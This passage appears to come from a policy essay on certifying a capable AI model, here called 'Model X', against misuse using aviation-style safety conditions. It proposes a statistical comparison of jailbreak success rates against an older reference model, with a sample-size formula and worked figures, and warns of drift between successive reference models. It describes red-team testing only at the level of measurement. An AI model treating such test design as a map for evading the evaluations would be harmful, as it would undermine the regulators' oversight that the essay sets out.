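Four of these conditions are complete. Conditions 2 and 3 borrow aviation's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. Conditions 5 and 6 use figures from the European code. The ten professionals and the budget come from its description of attackers from outside government. A foreign intelligence service would have far greater resources, so the authority might want a stricter version of condition 5 for a model this capable.

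The authority could write 30 minutes into condition 4, which is OpenAI's own limit for investigating an alarm. But it would not know whether that was short enough without evidence of how quickly Model X could do serious damage.

Condition 1 has two blanks because aviation's limit has no obvious counterpart in AI. The FAA counts failures per flight hour. An AI authority could count successful attacks per million requests, per user or per year, and a popular model would fare differently under each measure. The authority could avoid the blanks by requiring that no such attack succeed, but the standard applied in practice can then be lower and undefined, as it was for the 787's battery.

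A comparison could take the place of the missing number. The authority could require that, with its safeguards on, Model X give an unapproved user no more help than a named older model. Testers would try to build attacks with both models and compare the success rates, p₁ and p₂. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, they would need roughly this many independent attempts with each model:

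n ≈ 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

If the older model succeeds 5 per cent of the time and Model X 10 per cent, about 430 attempts with each are enough to detect the difference. If Model X succeeds 6 per cent of the time, testers need about 8,100 with each. That many attempts is practical for automated tests but much harder for tests with human experts. The comparison also reveals little about what an attacker could do with a jailbreak that the testers missed.

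The comparison could also drift if each new model became the reference for the next. Ten successive increases of one percentage point, each too small for the test to detect reliably, would raise the success rate from 5 to 15 per cent. EASA avoids a similar problem by assessing the latest change to an aircraft together with earlier ones. The AI authority would have to keep the same reference model for years and explain why that model's danger was acceptable.
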